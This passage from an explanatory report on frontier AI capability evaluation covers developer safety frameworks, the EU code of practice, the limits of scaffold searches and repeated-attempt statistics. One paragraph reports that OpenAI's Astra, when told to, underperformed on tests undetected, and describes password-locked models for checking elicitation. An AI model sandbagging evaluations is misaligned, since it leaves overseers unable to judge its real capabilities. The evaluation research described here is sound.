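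Google DeepMind (2025) uses what it calls early-warning evaluations and applies protective measures before a model reaches one of its critical capability levels. This safety buffer allows for some error in the tests. In April 2026, the company added "tracked capability levels" in certain domains.

Companies can follow the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to draw out a model's capabilities as well as relevant attackers could, and to test the model with scaffolds and tools like those people are expected to use with it. OpenAI (2026) has published a separate framework explaining how its practices fit the code and California's law on frontier AI.

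### What a search can and can't rule out

No finite search can prove that a better arrangement doesn't exist. Even if an evaluator tries 20 scaffolds and none improves the model's results, the next one could. QED-Nano, for example, showed a clear gain only in a much larger scaffold than the first ones tried.

The number of attempts also limits what a test of any single arrangement can show. If an agent fails all of 100 independent attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be as high as 3%, because an agent with that rate would fail all 100 about 5% of the time. With a 3% success rate, an attacker who could make 100 attempts and recognise a success would have a 95% chance of at least one.

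Developers have begun to acknowledge these limits. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating AI research, but added that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities, and it strengthened its safeguards before settling the question. Adding safeguards when a developer cannot rule out a danger is safer than waiting for proof, though it can mean adding some that turn out to be unnecessary.

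Searching also works less well if the model hides what it can do. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on purpose in tests, it could do so undetected. This doesn't show that Astra underperforms without instructions, but evaluators can't assume that monitoring would reveal it if it did. METR suggests checking the whole procedure on a model that researchers have trained to act less capable unless it sees a password. If the procedure recovers the hidden ability without the password, evaluators can place more trust in its results on other models.

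Tests of separate skills are still useful. When an agent fails a long task, they can help find the step that went wrong, using a fraction of the resources needed to run the whole task again. They can also rule out some abilities if a necessary skill is missing. For example, if an attack requires understanding machine code and the model can't do that, no scaffold that depends on the model for that step will succeed.

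This argument fails if another part of the system can supply the missing skill. That part might be a program that translates machine code into a more readable language, or a second model. Models that are safe when tested separately can be harmful in combination. The argument also fails if the model has the skill but lacked information it needed during the test. The scores of zero on ClawsBench came from the lack of a manual, so an evaluator should first check that the model had the necessary information. When a new tool or model can do the missing step, the evaluator has to test the whole system again.
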